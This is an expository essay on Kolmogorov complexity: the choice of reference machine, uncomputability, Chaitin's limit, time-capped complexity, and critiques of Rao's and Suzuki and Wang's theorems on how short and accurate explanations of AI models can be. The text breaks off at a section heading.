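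Kolmogorov expected the complexities given by reasonable choices of machine to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. On that estimate, the complexity of *War and Peace*, at roughly three million characters, hardly depends on the machine. Kolmogorov also thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 gives about the sequence 1100, because the difference between machines would be far larger than the answer.

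Functions that people can follow are closer in length to the string 0110 than to the text of *War and Peace*. In Python, `sum(x)%2` computes parity in 8 characters, or 64 bits. The rule `x[2]|(x[0]>x[1])` takes 16 characters, or 128 bits. Parity is therefore 64 bits shorter in Python, but a constant of a few hundred bits could easily reverse the order.

This is awkward for Rao's proposal to call a function interpretable if its complexity is at most some number k. The constant becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions, as Rao says, but if k represents what a person can hold in mind, the functions near the limit are simple, and the choice of machine can determine whether they count as interpretable.

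### Looking for a natural machine

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much an odd choice of machine can change a string's complexity. Given an ordinary universal machine and the results of a million coin flips, we can build a second machine that prints those flips if its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, the second machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, since it can run any program for the ordinary machine with one extra bit added. On this machine, the million coin flips have a complexity of 1.

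The same trick would make the coin-flip table the simplest of the four example functions. This does not contradict the invariance theorem, because a translator that lets the ordinary machine imitate the second machine must contain the coin flips, so c is about a million.

Most people would call the second machine rigged. Müller tried to formalize that judgement. The rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with a single bit, while the reverse takes a million, so perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that take long programs to imitate. To test this, Müller defined a random walk over all universal machines. The walk starts at one machine, feeds it random bits, and moves to whichever machine those bits make it imitate. If the share of time the walk spent at each machine approached a fixed value, that value would measure how natural the machine is.

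The walk does not settle. Müller constructed an infinite chain of universal machines in which the walk moves from the i-th machine to the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the chain forever. The walk does settle on some smaller collections of machines, but somebody has to choose the collection. Relabelling the outputs of all the machines in any collection that works gives another that works just as well.

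Müller argues from this that every attempt to remove the constant will fail. To measure an object's complexity, one must first decide which string stands for which object, and there are always several ways to do that. For example, a physicist describing a gas can list the particles' positions before their velocities, or the other way round.

Others have tried to restrict the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) considers accepting only machines that have short translators to and from an agreed reference machine, but notes that this just moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests debating the encoding instead, because an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is. In practice, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists prove only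 statements that hold for every universal machine.

By that strict standard, no ranking of two particular functions is absolute, because someone can always rig a machine to favour either one. A weaker standard is more useful. Suppose two people choose machines whose translators are at most c bits long. If one finds f more complex than g by more than 2c bits, the other will also find f more complex. With c at Kolmogorov's figure of hundreds of bits, both will rank the coin-flip table far above parity, but they may disagree on how parity ranks against the rule. The measure is therefore absolute for large differences between large objects, provided that everyone agrees to leave out rigged machines.

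### Most strings have no short program

One important fact holds on every machine, rigged or not: fewer than one n-bit string in 1,024 has a program that is shorter than the string by more than 10 bits. The proof is a count. Such a program has at most n − 11 bits, and the number of programs of that length or less is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1.

Each program prints at most one string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so the programs can print fewer than one in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. The true share is even smaller, because some programs never stop and others print a string of the wrong length or one that another program already prints. By the same count, programs can shorten fewer than one in 10³⁰ strings by more than 100 bits.

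This limit applies to Müller's rigged machine too. The machine gives one table a one-bit program, but only because its designer saw the coin flips first. If the designer chooses the machine before the coin flips, the resulting table will almost certainly have no short program.

Of the four example functions, the rule and parity each take around a hundred bits in Python. Parity needs an enormous decision tree, but a short program can compute it by counting the 1s in the input. The coin-flip table needs about 1,048,576 bits, because a program can include the whole table, and a much shorter program is very unlikely to exist.

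Describing the cipher table takes the program for the cipher plus the 128-bit key. A compact program for AES, a widely used cipher, takes at most a few thousand characters, and in a language with a built-in cipher a single command is enough. The difference, perhaps tens of thousands of bits, is an example of the constant for two real languages. Even the longer version is only a few per cent as long as the coin-flip table.

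No known method can tell the two tables apart in a practical amount of time without the key. Programmers rely on this to generate random numbers. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a library for numerical computing, does so by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on under a key, which is almost exactly how the cipher table was made.

### The table of perfect chess moves

The cipher table has low complexity and is hard to follow, but a cipher's designers intend it to be. Chess gives an example in which nobody has tried to hide anything. As *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) recounts, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that perfect play in a game like chess always leads to the same result, which is a win for one particular side or a draw. A simple procedure finds the moves:

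1. List every possible position, and mark those where the game is over as won, lost or drawn.
2. Work backwards. A position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. Repeat until nothing changes, and mark the rest as drawn.
3. For each position, write down a move that keeps the best result, choosing the quickest win where there is one. If several moves are equally good, take the first in alphabetical order.

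The result is a table of perfect play. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, so nobody could store the whole table, but tables exist for all positions with seven or fewer pieces. They take up about 140 terabytes, according to *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018). In one of these positions, White needs 545 moves to force mate if Black defends perfectly.

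The Kolmogorov complexity of the full table is only a few thousand bits, enough for a program containing the rules of chess and the three steps above. An average reader can understand this program in a few minutes. They will then know why every move in the table is correct, but they won't know what any of the moves are, or even whether White can force a win from the starting position. A grandmaster who had read the program would be no better at chess. In Scorzato's sense of interpretability, which leaves out the calculation, the reader understands the table completely and lacks only the time to calculate, but this understanding is not much use to a person who has to anticipate the next move.

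Suzuki and Wang make the more cautious claim that a short description is necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. People can read and remember only so much, so they can't understand a description that is too long, whatever it contains. A very long text can be easy to understand if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times. They argue that this is consistent with their claim, because a short program can print any such text, so it has a short description. The chess table shows why a short description isn't sufficient.

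The third step of the procedure greatly affects the table's complexity. If coin flips decided between equally good moves, the table would play just as well, but its complexity would be astronomically greater because it would contain a record of every flip. The difference would not matter to anyone who wanted to understand chess.

### Separating structure from noise

High complexity can therefore come from noise. The coin-flip table is the most complex of the four functions, but it contains nothing to understand. *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) criticizes K more generally for mixing the part of a description that records meaningful structure with the part that records irreducible randomness.

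Kolmogorov himself proposed a remedy at a conference in Tallinn in 1973, as Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, recounts. The idea is to describe a string x in two parts. The first part describes a set S of strings that contains x, and acts as a model of x. The second part says which member of S is x, which takes about log₂|S| bits. The total length is

K(S) + log₂|S|.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates this with a record of physical observations. The first part of the code describes the law of gravity and the settings of the experiment, and the second part describes the measurement errors.

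A good model should leave only noise for the second part. Formally, x should be a typical member of S, meaning that no description of x given S is much shorter than its number in a list of S's members. Finzi and colleagues write this condition as K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c, where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given S, and c is a small allowance. The sophistication of x, a term Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, is the complexity of the simplest set that meets this condition.

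Suppose we change 1% of the 20-input rule's outputs, chosen at random. Specifying which of the million lines are wrong takes about 84,700 bits, so the damaged rule is far more complex than the original. Nearly all of the increase is noise, as the two-part code shows.

| Function | Structure | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | about a hundred bits | none |
| Parity | less than a hundred bits | none |
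| Coin-flip table | an instruction to list all tables of this size | about 1,048,576 bits |
| Cipher table | the cipher's program | the 128-bit key |
| Rule with 1% errors | the rule and the error rate | about 84,700 bits |

Sophistication is a better guide to what there is to understand. Someone who learns the rule and the error rate understands the damaged rule as well as anyone can without memorising the errors. But sophistication gives low scores to all five functions and to the perfect chess table, so it is little use for ranking models by how hard they are to understand.

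Strings with high sophistication are also hard to find. Finzi and colleagues note that they exist, but that nobody can prove a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain level. Epstein's result is a more serious problem, because it shows that a very simple model is enough for every string except those that carry a lot of information about which programs eventually stop.

The reason is that the definition permits catch-all models. Suppose that the shortest program for *War and Peace* has k bits. Let S be the set of all strings that some k-bit program prints within N steps, where N is a fixed number that is huge but quick to write down. The description of S is very short and contains no information about Russia or novels, yet *War and Peace* is a typical member of S, so by this definition the novel has almost no structure.

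Epstein concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models, and practical methods use one, such as decision trees or networks of a certain design. The division between structure and noise then depends on the class, so someone must again decide which kinds of pattern count as structure.

### Putting the reader back in

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Kolmogorov started with this version and treated ordinary complexity as the special case in which y is empty. Having y can make the shortest program much shorter, and can never make it longer by more than a constant, because a program can ignore y. The difference K(x) − K(x | y) is the amount of information that y gives about x.

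If y stands for what a reader already knows, K(x | y) measures how much they still have to be told. The cipher table takes about 128 bits for a reader who knows the cipher, and almost none for one who also has the key. The coin-flip table takes a million bits for everyone except a person who has a copy. Müller's rigged machine can be seen as a reader who has memorised one table. Conditional complexity lets a researcher use the same ordinary machine for every reader and state each reader's knowledge explicitly, instead of leaving it implicit in the choice of machine.

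Nobody can write down everything a reader knows. Pan and Zhang had this problem when describing a human reader of handwritten digits. Kolmogorov reports a way around it for text. At Moscow State University, people tried to guess how passages of literature continued, and their success gave an upper limit on the complexity of the text for someone who knows the language and the style. The limits ranged from 0.9 to 1.4 bits per letter, compared with about five for a plain code for the Russian alphabet. One guesser, N. G. Rychkov, did much better than some colleagues.

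That method works because the guessers were real people with limited time. The machine in the definition of K(x | y) has no time limit, so anything a short program can compute from y counts as almost entirely known. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess needs only a short program to compute the table of perfect moves. A short program can also produce AlphaZero and everything in it from those rules. The four grandmasters had known the rules since childhood, so by conditional complexity they had almost nothing left to learn, even though they got better at AlphaZero's puzzles with training.

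## Why Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The proof is based on a puzzle that Bertrand Russell published in the early twentieth century and credited to G. G. Berry.

### From the Berry paradox to a proof

Only finitely many phrases have under sixty letters, so they can define only finitely many positive integers, and one of the remaining ones must be the smallest. The phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" seems to define that integer, yet it has only 57 letters.

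The usual answer is that "definable" is too vague, because no fixed rule determines which English phrases define which numbers. Programs avoid this problem, since a program either prints a given string and stops or it doesn't. If we replace "definable in under sixty letters" with "printed by a program of fewer than n bits", the paradox becomes a proof that one of our assumptions is false.

The assumption is that some program C computes the complexity of any string. We could then write a second program, the searcher:

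1. Go through all strings in order, shortest first.
2. Run C on each one.
3. Print the first string whose complexity is at least n, and stop.

The searcher always finds such a string, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of fewer than n bits. Its own length is a constant c, which covers C and the three instructions, plus the space needed to write down n. In binary, n has about log₂ n digits. Writing each digit twice, so that the searcher can tell where the number ends, takes about 2 log₂ n bits. If x is the string that the searcher prints, then

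n ≤ K(x) ≤ c + 2 log₂ n.

The left side holds because the searcher returns an x whose complexity is at least n, and the right side holds because the searcher is itself a program that prints x. But n grows much faster than its logarithm, so the two bounds cannot both hold when n is large.

Suppose c is 10,000 bits and n is 11,000. In binary, 11,000 has 14 digits, which take 28 bits when each digit is written twice. The searcher is then 10,028 bits long, but it prints a string that no program of fewer than 11,000 bits can print. This is a contradiction, so C cannot exist. The same argument works for a longer C if n is larger.

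The same argument rules out useful approximations. Suppose a program computes a safe underestimate for every string, meaning a number that never exceeds the string's true complexity. If we use this program in place of C, with the same 10,000-bit constant, it can never return 11,000, however long or random the string is. A safe underestimate therefore can't rise much above the length of the program that computes it. An estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of two is also impossible, because half of it would be a safe underestimate that could grow without limit.

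### Programs that never stop

We cannot compute K(x) by running every program up to the length of x and picking the shortest one that prints x, because some programs never stop. A program that has run for a year may be stuck in a loop, or it may be about to print x. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general test can determine whether a program will stop, a question known as the halting problem. With such a test, we could discard the programs that never stop, run the others to the end and find the shortest one that prints x. The Berry argument shows that no program can compute complexity, so it also proves Turing's theorem.

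Conversely, a program that computes K would provide a halting test. For each string of 2n bits, we could compute its complexity, run all programs of that length until one prints the string, and record how many steps this took. Let T be the largest of these numbers. For large n, any n-bit program that halts must do so within T steps. If one halted later than that, a slightly longer program could count its steps, run all programs shorter than 2n bits for the same number of steps, and print a 2n-bit string that none of them had printed. That string would have a complexity of at least 2n, but a program of little more than n bits would have printed it, which is a contradiction.

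It can be hard to tell whether even a tiny program will stop. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following a table of instructions for each of its internal states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 744-state machine stops only if the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is false. Mathematicians could not rule out that this machine would stop until the recent proof of the hypothesis, mentioned in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A general test for whether programs halt would have settled both conjectures.

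### No proof that a string is complex

Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that there is also a limit to proving that no short program prints a particular string. For any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check) that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is above L. All but finitely many strings have a complexity above L, so the system can prove the exact complexity of only finitely many.

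The proof uses another searcher, which goes through all possible proofs in the system, stops at the first proof that some string has complexity above n, and prints that string. The searcher's length is again a constant plus about 2 log₂ n, where the constant now covers a proof checker. If it stopped for a large n, a program much shorter than n bits would have printed the string, so the system would have proved something false. A consistent system can't do that, because it could also prove the opposite by following the searcher's run step by step. For large n, the searcher therefore runs forever, and no such proof exists.

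L is small, even for the standard foundations of mathematics. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 748-state machine that goes through the proofs of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) and stops only if it finds a contradiction. Its table of instructions takes about 17,000 bits. A machine that searched for statements about complexity would probably be about the same size, so L for ZF would be at most a few kilobytes on a reference machine that accepts such tables as programs.

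This is a problem for anyone who wants proof that a model is complex. If a company claims that its network, stored in a one-gigabyte file, has no short equivalent, ZF cannot prove that the file needs more than a few kilobytes. The person who flipped the coins for the coin-flip table can be practically certain that it has no short program, but only because they know how the table was made. An auditor who has only the table can't rule out that a cipher produced it.

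Simplicity is much easier to prove than complexity. A supplier could prove that a model is within Rao's limit of k bits by handing over a program of at most k bits that outputs the model, as long as the program finishes in reasonable time. But if k is above L, nobody could ever prove that a model exceeds the limit.

Chaitin's theorem applies to languages that can express every program, but not to weaker ones such as decision trees. We can prove that parity of 20 bits needs a decision tree of 1,048,575 questions, because a decision tree always finishes and its possible shapes are easy to reason about. A regulator could therefore use such a language to set enforceable upper and lower limits on complexity, although parity would be rated as extremely complex.

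### Upper bounds without an end

The length of any program that prints a string is an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity, and a search through all programs can keep improving that bound. The search runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that a program that never halts cannot block the others. The bound falls whenever the search finds a shorter program that prints the string.

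The bound reaches the exact complexity after a finite time and then stays there, but there is no general way to tell when it has done so. Even if the bound has not changed for ten years, a much shorter program that will output the string may still be running.

The cipher table shows how large the error can be. Someone without the key has no better bound than the size of the table, 1,048,576 bits, which is at least twenty times too high. The search would eventually find the cipher and its key, but with 2¹²⁸ possible keys, it would take far too long to be practical. An insight can lower a bound much faster than a search, as when someone recognises a long file of digits as π.

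### Machines small enough to check

People can settle the halting question for very small machines one machine at a time. In 1962 Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game, in which S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine starting on a tape of zeros takes before stopping. If such a machine runs for longer than S(n) steps, it will never stop, so a program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem. S is therefore uncomputable too, but individual values can still be proved.

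The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later, Allen Brady, who had proved the fourth value, predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum. An online collaboration released a proof in spring 2024.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. Blanchard and colleagues cut this to 181,385,789 by skipping variants that could not affect the result, and used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to settle whether each one stops. General methods worked for all but 13 of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so nobody could have found the loop by watching the machine run.

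It may be impossible to determine S(6), the largest number of steps a six-state machine can take before halting. The longest-running six-state machine found so far halts after more steps than a tower of powers of 2 whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Blanchard and colleagues believe that deciding whether some other six-state machines halt is a hard mathematical problem. Scott Aaronson conjectures that ZF cannot prove the value of S(20).

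A complete list of small machines also makes it possible to estimate the complexity of very short strings. The coding theorem links complexity to probability. If a universal machine runs a program chosen by coin flips, and m(x) is the probability that it prints x, then

K(x) ≈ log₂(1/m(x)),

a relation that Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, state for programs without a time limit. Part of it is easy to see. Coin flips produce a particular program of K bits with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so m(x) is at least that large. The theorem adds that all the other programs for x raise the probability by no more than a constant factor.

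The coding theorem method replaces the random program with a random small machine. A researcher runs every machine with, say, five states, and counts how often each string is on the tape when a machine stops. If one stopping machine in 1,024 produces a string, the estimate for that string is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the number of steps after which a five-state machine that is still running will never stop. Before this value was proved in 2024, researchers had to choose a cut-off and hope that the machines still running wouldn't have changed the estimates much.

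The method works only for very short strings. With fewer than 17 trillion machines, the estimate for any string that appears is at most 44 bits, and most longer strings never appear. The coding theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimates are close to K, because it applies to a universal machine, not a collection of small ones. At this scale, the choice of reference machine can affect the estimates more than the strings themselves do, as Kolmogorov warned about 0110 and 1100. The frequencies are exact and repeatable, but they are specific to one way of building small machines.

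### Capping the running time

Limiting how long programs may run avoids the halting problem. The time-capped complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. It can be computed by running each program for t steps, in order of length, until one prints x. This also makes lower bounds provable, because one can check that every shorter program fails. But the search quickly becomes impractical, since each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to run. A random 100-bit string would require running around 10³⁰ programs.

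Researchers have looked for a faster way and mostly found reasons to think none exists. They study a yes/no version called MINKT, which asks whether some program of at most s bits prints x within t steps. Goldberg and colleagues explain that MINKT is in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Here the solution is a program, and checking it means running it for t steps. They also report that if secure one-way functions exist, MINKT is not in P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

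A short program can print the cipher table in a few seconds, so the table's time-capped complexity is low, while that of the coin-flip table is almost certainly about a million bits. A fast algorithm for MINKT would therefore tell the tables apart without the key, which would break the cipher. A rough estimate is no easier to get, because even one that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction would separate the two tables.

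This argument is conditional. A proof that MINKT is outside P would also prove that P and NP differ, and that question was still open in December 2026, according to Computational Complexity. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. Many results about the hardness of other problems assumed this hypothesis, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, and nobody can now use it to argue that time-capped complexity takes exponential time to compute. However, the new algorithm for 3-SAT is only slightly faster than exponential, so it does not threaten one-way functions, and the cryptographic argument still holds.

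It is not known whether MINKT is NP-complete, which would make it as hard as any problem in NP. There is more evidence about a close relative, the minimum circuit size problem. The task is to decide, from the full list of a function's outputs (like the million-line tables for the 20-input examples), whether a circuit with at most s logic gates computes the function. Ilango's *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* gives what Ilango considers the strongest evidence yet that this problem is NP-complete. The result applies to an idealised setting with a random oracle, a shared source of random answers.

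Mazor and Pass (2026), in *Gap MCSP is not (Levin) NP-complete in Obfustopia*, show that under strong cryptographic assumptions, approximating circuit size and time-bounded complexity is not NP-hard under Levin reductions, which translate one problem into another and carry the solutions across too. This seems to be evidence against NP-hardness, but other kinds of reduction may still work. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) show, under assumptions about cryptography and the length of logical proofs, that several related problems are NP-hard under a looser kind of reduction but not under the stricter one.

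Someone studying a real model usually faces a harder version of the problem, because they know its outputs for only some inputs. They want the shortest program that matches those outputs, whatever it does on other inputs. For time-capped complexity, researchers have already proved that this version, where the string has gaps, is NP-hard under randomised reductions. They also need the program itself, and an answer to the yes/no question would only show whether a short one exists.

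These results all concern methods that must work for every string. Goldberg and colleagues point out that practical machine learning methods can succeed because real data has regularities that the worst cases lack. A search may therefore find the shortest program for a particular model, or one close to it, but there is usually no way to confirm that it has.

### Reporting a complexity figure

Every reported figure for Kolmogorov complexity is an upper bound relative to a stated language, except in the few cases that someone can check exhaustively. Researchers should therefore write "at most 128 bits in Python", not "128 bits". They should include the program so that others can run it and try to shorten it. They should also state any time limit used in the search.

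Upper bounds cannot reliably rank two models by complexity, because the model with the lower bound may be the more complex. For example, the 20-input rule with 1% of its outputs changed at random has a bound of about 85,000 bits. An analyst without the cipher key would report a bound of 1,048,576 bits for the cipher table and conclude that the damaged rule is much simpler. With the key, the cipher table's bound drops to at most tens of thousands of bits, which is lower than the damaged rule's.

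## What Kolmogorov complexity proves about explanations

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, but we can prove how the lengths of two shortest programs compare without knowing either length. The invariance theorem compares these lengths for two reference machines. Rao compares them for a model and its explanation, to find out how accurate a short explanation can be. Suzuki and Wang ask how short an explanation can be if it has no errors.

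### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Rao treats an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f and is simple enough for people. The functions that count as simple enough form the class

I_k = { g : K(g) ≤ k },

which contains every function that some program of at most k bits computes. The explanation error ε_f(k) is the smallest error that any function in this class can achieve. It can be an average over the inputs that the model meets, or the worst error on any possible input. Rao also defines the reverse quantity κ_f(δ), the smallest k that brings the error down to δ.

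In Python, the 20-input rule takes 128 bits, and "the output copies input 3" takes 32 bits (`x[2]`). If all input combinations are equally common, 32 bits are enough for an average error of one in eight, and 128 bits are enough for no error.

By Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation whose complexity is lower than the model's by more than a constant must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for the explanation would also compute the model, and the model's complexity couldn't be higher.

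The theorem does little more than restate the definition of complexity, and it guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input. For example, an electronic lock that accepts one password of a million random bits and rejects everything else has a complexity of about a million bits, because anyone with a program for the lock could use it to find the password. The explanation "it rejects everything" takes only a few bits and is wrong on one input out of 2^1,000,000.

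The theorem also allows a very large network to have a short, perfect explanation. If a one-gigabyte network computes the 20-input rule, the one-sentence rule explains its outputs without error. Rao's claim that no representation simpler than the model itself can explain it perfectly holds only if "the model itself" means its shortest program.

### How much error a short explanation costs

Rao's most informative theorem is about random functions, such as the coin-flip table. Any explanation written before the coins are flipped has a chance below 1 in 2^189,000 of matching at least three quarters of the table's 1,048,576 lines. Fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations have k bits or fewer, so if k is well below 189,000, it is practically certain that none of them matches that many lines.

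Rao states the theorem for explanations almost as long as the whole table, and in that form it is false. A program that contains the first 60% of the table and answers 0 everywhere else is about 400,000 bits shorter than the table but is right about 80% of the time. Vereshchagin and Vitányi studied this trade-off between length and error for individual strings in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Their estimates imply that about 198,000 bits, or 19% of the table's length, are enough to match three quarters of its entries. To do this, one chooses a collection of tables such that every possible table differs from at least one of them in at most 25% of its entries, then gives the number of the nearest one.

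At lengths people could comfortably read, random functions are much harder to explain. By a similar count, no 1,000-bit explanation matches more than about 52% of the coin-flip table, which is barely better than guessing.

For functions in general, complexity alone does not determine how the error falls as explanations get longer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the curve of error against explanation length can take almost any shape. For the 20-input rule with 1% of its outputs changed at random, the first hundred or so bits bring the error down to 1%, and removing that last 1% takes about 84,700 more. The curve for the cipher table probably has the opposite shape. In a language with a built-in cipher, a few hundred bits reproduce the table perfectly, but as far as anyone knows, a much shorter explanation is hardly better than guessing.

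This weakens Rao's argument that we should choose the simplest explanation with an acceptable error because extra complexity eventually brings diminishing returns. The returns do diminish eventually, because the error reaches zero and stays there, but before that point a few more bits can greatly reduce the error. De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, estimated such curves for real data by using ordinary compression programs in place of Kolmogorov complexity.

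### Models with many inputs

Rao also considers smooth models, whose output can change by at most L times the distance between two inputs. One way to explain such a model is to divide the input space into small cubes and record one output for each. Suppose every feature of an input is a number between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1. With two features, this method needs 64 cubes. With ten features, it needs about a trillion.

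Rao's calculation gives the length of one possible explanation, and a much shorter one may exist, so it does not support Rao's conclusion that models with many inputs are particularly hard to explain. For example, a model that always outputs 0.5 is smooth, and a single number explains it however many inputs it has. Rao also offers a separate lower limit on the error, but it fails for this constant model. Even if the limit were correct, the required length would grow only in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially.

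Some smooth models need very long explanations. One example divides the space of ten inputs into 4¹⁰ cubes and uses a coin flip for each cube to decide whether the output has a small bump upwards or downwards at the cube's centre. If the bumps are 0.125 high, the model is smooth enough, and any explanation within 0.1 of it reveals the direction of every bump, and so the results of 1,048,576 coin flips, as many as in the coin-flip table. Having many inputs therefore allows a model to be hard to explain, but a particular model with many inputs may be easy to explain.

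Real data also tends to fill only a small part of the space. Rao shows that if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface, the length of the explanation depends on the dimension of that surface. If each input has 1,000 measurements but the data lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

A local explanation can be short because it covers only the inputs close to a given one. For the coin-flip table, an explanation of one line and the 20 lines that differ from it by a single input needs only 21 recorded outputs. For smooth models, Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of the neighbourhood's radius. The proof works if the neighbourhood is so small that the output hardly changes within it, since one number is then enough. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao describes a program that finds which small region an input belongs to and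 returns that region's value. However, Rao does not count the bits needed to store these values, which are the coin flips in the model with bumps.

### Inputs that never occur

According to Rao, any explanation simpler than the model has an average error above zero. This is true for yes/no models if every input sometimes occurs, but it can be false if some inputs never occur.

Suppose a lender's model approves every applicant when input 3 is on and follows a fixed table of coin flips when it is off. The model's complexity is about 524,000 bits. If input 3 records that the applicant is an adult, and only adults can apply, "it approves everyone" is never wrong in practice. Rao's proof replaces the model with a simpler one that agrees with it on the inputs that occur. Rao treats this as a contradiction because a list of corrections would restore the original, but there is no contradiction, since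 that list would contain about half a million coin flips.

Average error is therefore a much easier standard to meet than worst-case error, and the choice between them depends on who picks the inputs. "It rejects everything" describes the electronic lock very well for people who type at random, but a burglar wants the one code that opens it. The lender's explanation would also become inaccurate if the lender began to accept applications from minors. Rao recommends the worst-case measure for safety-critical systems.

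### The impossibility theorem for regulators

Under Rao's "regulatory impossibility" theorem, no set of rules can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. Rao starts from a complexity threshold k for human understanding. Unrestricted models can be arbitrarily complex, so some will exceed k, and any explanation of them that stays below k will have some error. Rao then asserts that this error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows.

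That last step does not follow, because the lock can be arbitrarily complex while the average error stays close to zero. The worst-case error can be tiny too. For example, a model could output 0.5 plus or minus a billionth, with a coin flip deciding the sign for each input. This model can be enormously complex, but the explanation "0.5" is never off by more than a billionth.

A weaker version of the theorem is correct. If regulators permit every possible function, they permit some that have no short and accurate explanation, such as the coin-flip table. But regulators could ban the coin-flip table without losing anything useful. Rao's argument works only if capability requires complexity, and the table of perfect chess moves is a counterexample. Its moves are better than those of any person or machine, yet its complexity is only a few thousand bits.

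The threshold k is also a problem, because Rao gives neither a value for it nor a way to measure it. Even with a value, Chaitin's theorem implies that once k exceeds a few kilobytes, nobody can prove that a particular model has no explanation of at most k bits with an acceptable error. Rao advises regulators to check whether a requirement is feasible before imposing it. There may be no way to show that a requirement is infeasible, although a supplier can show that one is feasible by producing an explanation.

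Rao also assumes, without evidence about people, that complexity measures the mental resources needed for understanding. The impossibility theorem needs only the weaker assumption that everything people understand has a short program. Even this is doubtful when people already know the material. A bilingual reader can predict most entries in a large English–French dictionary, although no short program produces it. Conditional complexity would allow for such knowledge, but then k would have to be stated together with a description of the reader.

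### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang avoid some of these problems by making a smaller claim about people. They prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four of these conditions:

1. The system works in a complex environment, where no short program can produce the correct outputs from the inputs.
2. The system performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation.
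4. The explanation is completely faithful.

Complete faithfulness here means that an interpretation program fixed in advance can read the explanation and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Suzuki and Wang point out that their result also covers a model's internal workings if one treats the internal values as part of the output.

They don't define interpretability. Their proof uses only shortness, which they treat as necessary for interpretability but not sufficient. That is enough to prove impossibility, because if no faithful explanation is short, none is interpretable, whatever else interpretability requires. By their figures, a person would need about 14 years of non-stop reading to get through the weights of a model with seven billion parameters stored at 8 bits each, even though those weights are a completely faithful explanation of the model.

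To measure performance they use log perplexity. If the model gives the correct output y a probability Q(y | x) for input x, the log perplexity is −log₂ Q(y | x), so a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits and certainty gives 0. Their inequality is

E[−log₂ Q(Y | X)] + E[explanation length] + small terms ≥ E[K(Y | X)],

where E stands for the average over inputs X and correct outputs Y, and the explanation length is in bits. The proof builds a program that prints the correct output:

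1. Start with the explanation, from which the program can calculate the model's probabilities.
2. Use the probabilities to construct a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. An output with probability 1/8 gets a codeword of about 3 bits.
3. Add the codeword for the correct output. The program decodes it and prints the output.

This program consists of the explanation, a codeword about as long as the log perplexity, and some fixed code. It can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces the output from the input, which gives the inequality.

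The right side of the inequality uses the complexity of individual outputs because two simpler choices fail. The rule that generates the outputs can be hugely complex for irrelevant reasons, such as a tiny change to the probability of one obscure output, which a simple model could ignore and still predict almost as well. Entropy, the average unpredictability of the outputs, fails because log perplexity alone is always at least as large, so the inequality would hold even with an empty explanation.

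### What the inequality requires for a 500-word reply

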